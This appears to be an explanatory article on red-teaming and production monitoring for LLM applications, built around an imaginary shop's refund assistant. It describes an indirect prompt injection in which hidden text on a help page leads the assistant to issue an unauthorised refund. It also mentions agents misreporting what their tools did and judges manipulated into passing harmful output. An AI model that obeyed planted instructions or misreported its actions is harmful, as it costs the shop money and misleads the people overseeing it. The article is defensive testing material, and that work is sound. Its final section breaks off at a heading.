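# Combining security red-teaming tools with production monitoring for LLM applications

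## LLM applications, their failures and the tools that test them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An LLM application is software that calls such a model and adds prompts, data retrieval, tools and business rules around it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and document search systems. These additions matter for testing because they determine how much damage a mistake can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous once the same model has permission to write to a database.

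Teams that ship LLM applications often use one set of tools before release and another afterwards. Before release they practise red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find failures before real attackers or users do. After release they record and score what the application does for its users. Research has a similar split. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes software engineers who check that AI systems function correctly and AI researchers who look for vulnerabilities, and finds that the two lines of work are largely independent. Each stage of testing or monitoring is a layer, and using more than one is worthwhile because a layer may catch a failure that another missed.

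### A support assistant in an online shop

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that reads order records and help pages and can issue refunds. The shop refunds goods within 14 days of delivery, and only to the original means of payment. Researchers test customer-service agents (applications in which the model chooses which tools to call) on very similar shops. The shop in the retail part of τ-bench, a common test for these agents, has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records, according to *CAST* (2026).

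A customer writes that the kettle from order 10482 leaks and asks for a refund. The application first builds a prompt, the full text the model will receive, from the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. It then searches the help pages for passages that resemble the customer's message and adds the best matches to the prompt. This step is retrieval, and generating a reply with the retrieved passages in the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

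The application then calls the model, which has no direct access to the order database. The model returns text in a fixed format that requests a tool call, in this case a lookup of order 10482. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt: one kettle, £38 on a Visa card, arrived nine days ago. The application calls the model again, and the model returns a request to refund £38 to that card. The code sends the money, and in a last call the model writes the reply that the customer sees.

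A trace is the record of one such request, and a span is one step in it, such as a model call or a tool call. Many tools produce traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of libraries for producing and sending traces, metrics and logs. The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

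| Step in the kettle request | Fields a trace normally has | Fields the team must switch on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole request, and each model call | Model requested, model that answered, token counts (the length of the text in and out) | Standing instructions, customer's messages, replies |
| Help-page search | Name of the data source | Search text, pages found and their relevance scores |
| Refund | Name of the tool, identifier of the call | Amount and card sent to the tool, result |

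OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default because it is bulky and often sensitive. For production, it recommends storing the content separately with its own access controls. With the default settings, the shop's engineers could see that a refund tool ran, but not the amount refunded or which help page the model had read. OpenTelemetry also lets a trace include an evaluation's name and score. The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names may change.

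### Three failures

Another customer asks whether they can still return a coat that arrived five weeks ago. The policy allows returns for 14 days, but the assistant replies, politely and fluently, that the shop accepts them for 60. The search may have returned an outdated page, or there may have been no page on the point and the model generated a plausible number. This is a quality failure, because the answer is wrong even though nobody attacked the system and every component ran without an error.

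Companies can be liable for such replies. The standard case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's bereavement page ruled out claims made after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the ruling is evidence about liability but not about language models. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers charging businesses for chatbot answers that merely sound like policy.

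LLM assistants that handle payments can make mistakes with them. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a test conversation about a $989.70 tablet that the customer had bought with a gift card. The agent offers to refund the money to a Mastercard, which the test shop's policy forbids. This does not seem to be an isolated error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 26 airline customer-service tasks and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria, counted the violations, so its errors affect the exact rates.

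The security failure starts on a help page where the shop lets customers post questions. Suppose an attacker posts a question that includes a line telling the support software to refund the reader's latest purchase without a return. The line is in white type on a white background, so human visitors don't see it. The attacker then asks the support software a question that brings up the page. The search step copies the page into the prompt, including the hidden line, and nothing there reliably separates that line from the shop's own instructions. The model outputs a refund request, and the shop's code issues the refund.

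Prompt injection is text from a user, document or tool that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text arrives through outside content such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The distinction matters for the shop because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's normal work, so issuing one to the wrong person violates no safety policy.

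Planted text can also be a false statement with no instruction in it. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user wants a short status update on a support ticket. A customer's comment on the ticket says that someone at the company promised a full refund and a discount. A summary that repeated this claim as fact could lead the company to pay the refund, just as a planted instruction could.

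Drift, the remaining failure, is a change in the application's behaviour over time. The shop's code requests its model by an alias, a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. After the provider does this, the new model sometimes skips the order lookup and answers from the general policy. The share of correct refund answers falls from, say, 95% to 88%, but no error message appears. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a travel assistant begins to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first, and notes that monitoring only errors and response times would never reveal the change.

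Providers do change their services in this way. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek kept one model name in continuous use from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions, and Anthropic's documentation states that its aliases "update over time". All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot. Pinning helps, but a provider can still change the filters, routing or hidden instructions around a fixed model.

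The size of the effect varies widely. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to one of its models. It also cites a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% in three months. A change in formatting alone could lower that share, but such a change could still break an application that passes the output directly to another program.

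### Why ordinary software tests miss them

A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. This works for much of the shop's assistant. Ma and colleagues divide an LLM application into a shell of ordinary code, a layer that assembles the prompts, and the model itself, and they consider standard unit and integration tests directly applicable to the shell. The shop should, for example, test that its refund function rejects any amount above the order total. That rule would also limit what an attacker could steal through an injected instruction, but it wouldn't prevent the 60-day answer.

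LLM applications are hard to test, for one reason, because their outputs vary between runs. Commey explains in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) that even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, a model may give slightly different answers because of hardware arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Correct answers can also be worded in many ways, so tests that require an exact match reject good replies.

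The substance of responses varies between runs, as well as the wording. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. *CAST* measures this consistency with pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. A team learns little about consistency from a single passing test. If the assistant handles the kettle request correctly in 90% of runs, the chance that eight independent runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

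Inputs are open-ended too. Customers may ask to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues. The models they tested differed widely in how well they coped with rephrasing, though most handled simulated technical faults well. Nobody can list every phrasing in advance, and people who write tests tend to miss the same cases they missed when they built the application. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build complete customer-service agents from a business's records. The best builder's agents passed 23.9% of simulated conversations that the builder had never seen, compared with 82.2% for a reference version by experts. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the builders checking their work against their own tests, which missed the same cases. Human teams have this problem too, and attackers look for the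 inputs that nobody tried.

Finally, an application's behaviour can change without any edit to its code. Software teams usually run their tests when somebody edits the code, so a provider's update or a new comment under a help page may not trigger them. Even when a team notices a change, it may struggle to explain it. Chishti and colleagues had a model write a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change at the provider, but their repeated runs of identical prompts also varied, so chance could explain the result. A customer has no sure way to tell the two apart from outside.

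### Four kinds of tool

A red-teaming tool, such as NVIDIA's open-source scanner Garak, sends attacks to the application and grades the responses. The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour. Individual findings are often more useful. A finding is a confirmed failure, recorded with its input, the expected behaviour and the version tested. *TACT-Bench* (2026), for example, tests conversational attacks on a retail agent that has tools for looking up customers, handling returns and issuing credit. One family of scenarios concerns refunds to unauthorised destinations. It also includes legitimate refund requests, because an assistant that refused every refund would resist every attack but be useless.

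In offline evaluation, an evaluation harness runs the application on a fixed set of test cases, outside live use, and scores the results. TruLens, an open-source Python library, is a current tool for this. Commey built a small harness in which one small model passed 26 of 30 questions about supplied documents. When some generic rules were added to the user's prompt, it passed 9. The result shows that a seemingly harmless edit can break something, though 30 cases and one small model are not enough to show that generic rules are bad in general. A regression test is one that a team reruns after each change to check that a fixed failure has not returned. A release gate automatically blocks a change from shipping when such test results fall below a threshold.

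A guardrail is a check that blocks or changes an input, output or action while the application runs. Galileo sells guardrails to large companies. *LedgerAgent* describes a research version, a policy layer that intercepts a proposed change to the shop's records and returns the reason to the model. In the imaginary shop, a guardrail like this could stop a refund to the wrong card before any money moved.

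A monitoring platform stores traces from a running application and offers search, scoring, dashboards and alerts. Vendors often call this observability. Langfuse is a widely known open-source example. Teams use these platforms for online evaluation, which means scoring live requests, usually a sample, as they are handled or afterward. Teams also use them for canary releases, in which a small share of live traffic goes to a new version before everyone gets it.

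Most products fit more than one of these descriptions. Imoh's *Top 10 Best LLM Observability Tools in 2026* lists Langfuse as a platform for tracing, evaluation and prompt management. LangSmith, a commercial rival, stores traces and also runs regression tests before deployment. The list includes Braintrust mainly for blocking regressions in the release process, and Galileo for both evaluation and guardrails. None of the ten products is listed as a red-teaming tool. Product names are therefore a poor guide to what a team has covered, and it is safer to sort by function. A product counts as a monitoring platform when it stores live traces and as an evaluation harness when it runs fixed test sets.

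## Security testing before release

An automated red-team run generates attacks from a description of an application, sends them and grades the responses. The team behind the shop's support assistant would do this on a test copy with invented customers and no real money, because a successful attack will make the assistant issue a refund. The walk-through below uses Promptfoo, an open-source tool that OpenAI now owns.

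### An automated run, step by step

The team first writes down what the application is for and what it must never do. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, this description is optional but greatly improves both the attacks and the grading, and it should cover who the user is and what that user may see and do. For the shop, the team would write that the user is a logged-in customer who may see only their own orders, and would include the refund policy. If the team leaves out the rule about the means of payment, the grader has no basis for flagging a refund to a stranger's card.

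Next, the team chooses which risks to test for. Promptfoo has plugins for more than 50 types of vulnerability, each generating malicious inputs of one type. The shop would pick the plugins that test for access to other people's records, unauthorized tool use and instructions planted in retrieved documents. It could also enter its refund rule as a custom policy and have Promptfoo generate attempts to break it.

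A language model then writes the attacks. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the program on the tester's machine requests them from the company's cloud service, and "strategies" change how each attack reaches the target. Some only re-encode the text, while others spread a request over a conversation. A typical run has several hundred inputs.

An attack can be as simple as one message and one reply. Iterative strategies use each reply to write a better attack, and stop when the grader reports a success or the attempts run out. All of this testing requires permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for the company's own service, allows customers to test only code and other assets that they own or have express authority to test.

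An LLM judge grades the responses, but when an assistant has tools, its replies are weak evidence of what it did. The model may write that it cannot help after the shop's code has already sent the money, or report a refund that never happened. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* therefore recommends giving the grader a summary of the trace, which can also guide the next attack. In its example, which could also occur at the shop, a support agent calls the refund tool without first confirming who owns the account.

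The final report sorts the failures by category and severity, and includes the raw inputs and outputs and some suggested fixes. Each failure is only a grader's verdict, so someone has to confirm it before it counts as a finding.

A successful attack that the grader misses is counted as a pass, so a person should read some of the passes too. In NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a consultant at the security firm used Promptfoo to attack a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. The chatbot had three tools, and only its prompt restricted ordinary users to one of them. Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of the tests passed. The consultant then found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which cut the pass rate to 86.66%. One test moved the result by 6.67 points, so the run must have had 15 tests, and the grader had caught one of two real failures. With an iterative strategy,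 the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or four failures in 15. The difference between two failures and four could easily be luck, so it is little evidence that the iterative strategy works better.

### Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Garak is the broadest of the three best-known open-source tools. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, which has more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts designed to provoke one weakness, and a detector checks each response for it. The weaknesses range from jailbreaks and prompt injection to leaked training data and invented software packages. By default, Garak runs every active probe against the target, generates five responses to each prompt, logs every attempt, and records the hits in a separate file. It can attack a complete application as well as a bare model. However, a default scan has no description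 of the shop, so it probably won't test the 14-day refund rule.

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. It began as a set of scripts in 2022, according to SecurityWeek, and Microsoft released it publicly in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Version 1.2.1 combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing, and a Python framework for building custom campaigns (Microsoft, *PyRIT*). The framework is the main reason for a security team to choose PyRIT, although someone has to write and maintain the campaign code. A tester at the shop could script a conversation that opens with a genuine question about an order and works towards a refund on someone else's, then run many variations of it through the same web interface that customers use.

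Promptfoo keeps the whole test in a configuration file, so engineers can store it beside the application's code and rerun the test when either changes. A team can also use the results to block a release. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026), a comparison updated on 9 November, lists 0.125.1 as the latest version of Promptfoo.

| | Garak 0.18.0 | PyRIT 1.2.1 | Promptfoo 0.125.1 |
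| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the team supplies | A target and, if it wants, a choice of probes | A target and, for custom campaigns, Python code | A configuration file with the purpose, plugins and strategies |
| Main source of attacks | A library of probes, some of them adaptive | Built-in scans, scripted campaigns and human testers | Models that write attacks for the application described |
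| A natural job at the shop | Scanning a new model before adopting it | Exploring refund fraud over a long conversation | Repeating refund and privacy attacks after each change |

The three tools overlap more than the table suggests. All of them can scan from the command line, and all have some attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Agent Security Index compares 16 tools by licence, release date and stated purpose, but it has no laboratory results yet, so it does not show which of the three finds the most real failures.

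### What an attack success rate depends on

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N attacks, M(xᵢ) is the target's response, and E is the grader, which returns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the target, but also on which attacks and grader the team chooses, and both choices can change it substantially.

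The attacks have to suit the application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the attack success rate means little unless the attacks concern banking. Likewise, the shop's assistant might refuse every request for bomb-making instructions but still refund the wrong person.

Many attack sets come from existing datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, ten of whom had reused existing ones. These ten usually inherited the original definition of harm, and several complained of repetition. One said a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, most of them the same action reworded. The interviews are good evidence about where public attack sets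 come from, but they reveal little about how product security teams work, because fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and the recruiters screened out work on security exploits.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose each attack prompt has a 5% chance of working each time the tester sends it. If the tester sends every prompt five times, as Garak does by default, about 5% of the responses will show a successful attack. But if the tester counts a prompt as successful when any of its five attempts works, the rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 attempts, it is 64%. A tool that retries until it succeeds will tend to report a higher rate than one that counts single responses, even on the same application.

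Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They liken ignoring this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Published rates often don't meet these conditions. According to Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, different choices about attempts, prompts and success criteria can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

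An average can also combine very different cases. A 5% success rate may mean that every prompt works one time in 20, or that one prompt in 20 always works and the rest never do. Repeated attempts raise the any-success rate only in the first case. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied. Two versions of an application can therefore have the same average but differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to a persistent attacker.

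Grader error may be the biggest problem of the three. Erez and colleagues ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompt–response pairs. They graded every pair with both Garak's default detectors, which mostly match words and patterns, and an LLM judge. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one of those six, called "Misleading", they disagreed on 97%, so the category's success rate depended almost entirely on the choice of grader.

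They found that a reported score could move by up to 33% in either direction. Replacing the default detectors in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They measured accuracy as agreement with a third model, and a check against human labels supported that model's verdicts. They tested version 0.13.2, so the exact figures may not hold for the current release, but the general problem will remain because a keyword detector can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a successful attack.

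LLM judges also make mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the output's style raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made the judge classify every harmful response as safe.

Even a fairly good grader can distort a low attack success rate. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader catches 80% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures, it will flag 8 successes and about 30 failures. The reported rate is then 3.8% instead of 1%, and nearly four in five flags are wrong.

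The shop can still use the measure to compare last week's assistant with this week's if it keeps the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader fixed. It shouldn't compare its 4% with a figure from a vendor's brochure. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) identifies problems at every stage of such testing, from choosing the data to grading the responses, and proposes guidelines for reducing them.

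### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose the shop sends 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. A true success rate above about 1% would produce this result less than one time in 20, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. For n attacks with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

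The last column below gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile attempts succeeds if the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 hostile attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The 63% comes from 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. A flaw with a 0.1% success rate is also hard to find before release, since a test of 300 attacks would miss it 74% of the time. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. The shop could survive a stolen £38 refund, but it should be much less willing to risk an attack that exports its customer records.

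These bounds are optimistic for most real runs. A run of 300 attacks across ten risk categories has only 30 in each, so the bound for refund fraud alone is 9.5%. If the grader also misses half of the successful attacks, as in NVISO's very small first run, finding no successes in 300 attempts rules out overall rates above about 2%, rather than 1%.

Repetition can distort the bound more than either. JailBench, a Chinese-language test set that Srivastava and colleagues describe, expands 540 harmful requests into 10,800 attack prompts. If a model resisted all of them, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.03%. But the 20 or so variants of each request may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the run would contain only 540 independent trials, and the bound would be about 0.6%. The five responses that Garak generates for each prompt raise the same problem, especially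 at low temperature. A cautious team would count distinct prompts, or even distinct attack ideas, before calculating the bound.

Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation for another tool, warns that a clean run is "evidence, not a guarantee" of safety.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that hostile users draw their attacks at random from the set the team tested. A real fraudster reads the assistant's refusal, changes the story and tries again, so each attempt depends on the one before. The fraudster can also try attacks that no plugin covers. Once an attack works, the fraudster will repeat it and perhaps post it online, and the 0.1% from the test no longer indicates the next attempt's chance of success.

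The 63% estimate can also be far too high. If all 1,000 hostile messages are copies of one well-known jailbreak that the assistant resists, they will probably all fail. This is a reason to distrust the precise figure but hardly a reason to feel safe, because the shop has more to fear from attackers who don't copy old jailbreaks.

Attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to a defence than when they are fixed in advance. Srivastava and colleagues report a comparison, apparently *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), that covers a broad set of recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates were near zero in fixed tests, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. The second figure describes what a determined and skilled attacker can achieve, not the share of hostile messages that get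 through on an ordinary day. Still, it is strong evidence that a near-zero rate on a fixed test set does not show that a defence will hold against someone who studies it.

Models can also become easier to attack in longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models became 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English, yet 19 of their 22 interviewees tested only single messages. This gap matters for a support assistant because customers normally explain a problem over several turns, and an attacker can do the same.

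A test report should therefore describe the attacks that were tried as well as their success rate. Instead of reporting only "0% attack success", the shop might record that 3,000 attempts from 400 distinct prompts all failed, that the tool could revise each attack up to ten times, and that one tester then spent two days manually trying to get a refund. Readers could then judge what kind of attacker the assistant has already faced.

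### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks so that people can compare the scores, whereas red teaming looks for failures in one system. A good tester changes the attacks as they learn about that system. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes this distinction between benchmarking and red teaming among eight lessons that Microsoft's red team drew from its own work, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

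SafetyBench, for example, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety in English and Chinese. A high score suggests that a model recognises dangerous situations, but the shop couldn't learn from it whether a planted comment can trigger a refund. HarmBench is closer to red teaming because it tests whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, but it standardises the behaviours and scoring to make results comparable. Red-teaming tools can also work like benchmarks. NVIDIA fairly calls Garak a red-teaming kit, but a Garak scan that uses only fixed probes is in effect a benchmark.

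Conventional penetration testers look for exploitable weaknesses in networks, servers, code and access controls. They might find that the shop's refund service accepts requests from anyone on the internal network. That fault has a definite cause, and engineers can usually fix it and show that the fix works. A red-team attack on a model, however, may work on the fourth try and fail on the fifth, and changing the prompt may only make the attack succeed less often.

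NVISO's chatbot shows why a team needs both red-teaming and code review. Promptfoo exposed the problem through conversation, but the underlying fault was that no code checked the user's permissions before a tool ran. Someone reading the code could have found this without sending a prompt. To fix such faults, Promptfoo advises developers to enforce permissions in ordinary code and to treat every tool the model can call as if it were open to the public. With a permission check in the shop's refund service, a successful injection could not refund another customer's order.

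Red teams for generative AI could usefully adopt some practices from cybersecurity. Srivastava and colleagues summarise a 2025 Software Engineering Institute report that compared red teaming in the two fields. Most AI efforts focused on prompts and jailbreaks, with little analysis of who might attack and why. Cybersecurity teams had established methods for imitating particular adversaries, working in stages and reporting their findings.

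### Human testers and the case for automation

When Microsoft released PyRIT, it said the tool would automate tedious tasks and point experts to areas worth exploring, but was "not a replacement for manual red teaming", according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's review of 100 products similarly concluded that automation increases coverage and human oversight remains indispensable. The review's breadth makes it valuable, but it is one company's account of its own work and not a controlled comparison, so it cannot show how many failures people or the tools would have found alone.

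Human testers are most useful where the harm depends on context. A fraud investigator at the shop knows which excuses dishonest customers use and which refunds are hard to recover, while a general attack generator has only the team's purpose description to work from. People are also needed to check the grades, since an automated grader can make the same mistake thousands of times. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, one of whom pointed out that a machine cannot reliably judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work. But none of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, and only eight reported any human evaluation of their results.

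They had practical reasons. One interviewee said that human evaluators were very hard to recruit. Another had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. The main argument for automating the tests is that software can send several hundred attacks after every change to a prompt, in every risk category, and no team of people will do that for long. For even the 0.1% bound, the shop would need 3,000 attempts with no successful attack, which software can run far more easily than a person can.

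Automated attacks cover only the categories that somebody selected, in the languages that the models handle well. Srivastava and colleagues argue that guardrails work best in English and that AI attackers built on similar models share this bias, so sending more attacks does not correct it. Red-team traffic can also break a model provider's terms of use. One interviewee's laboratory lost its OpenAI account for this reason, so a team should clear its plans with the provider before a large run.

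Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated testing and saving human experts for complex or novel attacks. Their review is broad, with 4,340 records from five databases for 2022 to 2025, but it does not pool results to estimate how much either method finds. They also excluded preprints from their search, although they cite many. The recommendation is sensible on cost grounds alone, but people should also read a sample of the responses that the grader passed.

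The shop might run automated tests after each change and spend a few days on manual testing before giving the assistant a new power, such as issuing refunds without a human's approval. The manual testers should focus on long conversations, planted documents and the shop's own refund rules. The team can turn any successful attack they find into a regression test.

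## Monitoring and evaluation in production

Once the shop's assistant is live, its inputs come from customers instead of the team's tests. The team cannot read every conversation, so it uses a monitoring platform to help pick out the few that a person should read.

### From a request to a score

Engineers first add code to the assistant to emit a span for each step. They can write it by hand or load a plugin that records the steps automatically, as Arize's *How Tracing Works* explains for Phoenix, the company's monitoring platform. An exporter then sends the spans to a program called a collector. The Phoenix server is both the collector and the interface where engineers read the traces. The kettle request would appear there as one trace with seven spans: the whole request, the help-page search, three model calls, the order lookup and the refund.

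A team can also put a separate collector between the application and the platform. According to Arize, such a collector can alter, filter, batch or sample spans and send copies to several destinations. It is a convenient place to remove card numbers. But if the collector drops a span, the platform never receives it, so nobody can look it up when a customer complains later.

Once the traces are in the platform, evaluators score some of them. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* describes two kinds of evaluator. An LLM judge handles questions that require understanding language, such as whether a reply is relevant, while a code evaluator runs a fixed check, such as whether a required field is present. The shop could have a judge compare each reply with the 14-day returns policy, and use a few lines of code to check that each refund went to the card on the order. The code check costs almost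 nothing to run and is almost never wrong if the records are right.

In Langfuse, a rule uses filters and a sampling rate to determine which requests each evaluator scores. Before switching a rule on, users can see how many requests from the past seven days match it and, for an LLM judge, roughly what the scoring will cost. Once the rule is on, new scores appear beside the traces, with the judge's reasoning.

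Braintrust's *Score production traces* describes a further choice between scoring single spans and whole traces. A judge given only the assistant's last message can assess its politeness but can't detect that it contradicts a promise from three turns earlier. Attaching data too late is an easy mistake, according to the same documentation, because Braintrust starts scoring when a span ends and its filters read only the data present at that moment. If the shop's code attaches the reply a moment later, a rule that requires a reply will silently skip the request.

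After the evaluators run, reviewers can label traces by hand in Langfuse's queues, and Langfuse can also attach customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those traces. Reviewers should label some unflagged traces as well as the flagged ones, so that the team can find problems the evaluators missed.

Teams can set up alerts so they know when to check the monitoring data. With Langfuse's *Alerts*, the user picks a metric and a time window, such as the average score over the past hour, and sets a threshold. When the metric crosses the threshold, the platform can post to a Slack channel, call another program or start a workflow on GitHub.

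### Operations, quality and security

"Monitoring" can refer to at least three activities, and a team that does one may believe it has done them all. Databricks' *What is Lakehouse Monitoring for generative AI?* separates operational metrics, such as latency and cost, from quality metrics, such as correctness. The third activity is security monitoring, which means looking for people who abuse the system.

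| Activity | Question at the shop | Typical signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational monitoring | Do replies arrive promptly and at a normal cost? | Response time, error rate, tokens per request |
| Quality monitoring | Is the answer right? | Judge scores, code checks, customer ratings |
| Security monitoring | Is someone abusing the assistant? | Injection-detector flags, refunds to unfamiliar cards, repeated attempts from one account |

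An operational dashboard would show no problem with the assistant's 60-day returns answer, and a reply to a fraudster may get top scores for accuracy and tone.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It adds human factors, legal compliance and large-scale social effects to roughly the three categories above, for a total of six. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the paper describes best practice in the field as nascent.

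Platforms that grew out of software operations tend to present monitoring in terms of cost and quality. When Langfuse (2026) launched its alerts in June, its three examples were a cost spike, a drop in quality and slower responses. A team can use the same feature to build a security alert but must supply its own detector.

All three activities record what has happened, whereas a guardrail acts beforehand. The same classifier can serve as a guardrail, by checking a help page and removing it before the model reads it, or as a monitor, by checking the stored trace a minute later. The team should probably configure it differently in each role, because a guardrail's false alarm can deny an honest customer a refund, while a monitor's false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time.

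### Rare attacks and false alarms

Those minutes add up because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop has grown to one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks, or 90, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. The team gets about 10,090 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real attack.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

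share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When attacks are very rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 100 of the shop's 10,099 alerts would be real, which is hardly an improvement. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more.

| False-positive rate | Share of traffic scored | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
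| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | All | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | All | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | All | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | Random 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | Random 10% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

At one minute per alert, reviewing the alerts in the top row takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one person could review a day's alerts in a little over three hours.

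Real detectors also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. If one request in ten is an attack, 89% of its alerts are real, but if one in a thousand is, only 7% are. At the shop, where one request in 10,000 is an attack, the same error rates would mean that less than 1% of alerts are real.

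False alarms also increase with the number of checks per request. The kettle request brings three pieces of outside text into the prompt: the help pages, the order record and the result of the refund. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of such texts and its errors are independent, screening all three will raise a false alarm on about 3% of requests. The shop would then face about 30,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One popular open detector flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs, which was enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks.

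Grouping alerts by account is an easy partial remedy. Someone who sends 20 attacks will collect about 18 flags, compared with an average of 0.2 for an honest customer who sends 20 messages. A reviewer who starts with the most-flagged accounts will therefore find persistent attackers quickly. Grouping doesn't help against an attacker who opens a new account for each attempt, and an honest customer with unusual phrasing may trigger the detector every time.

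### What to sample

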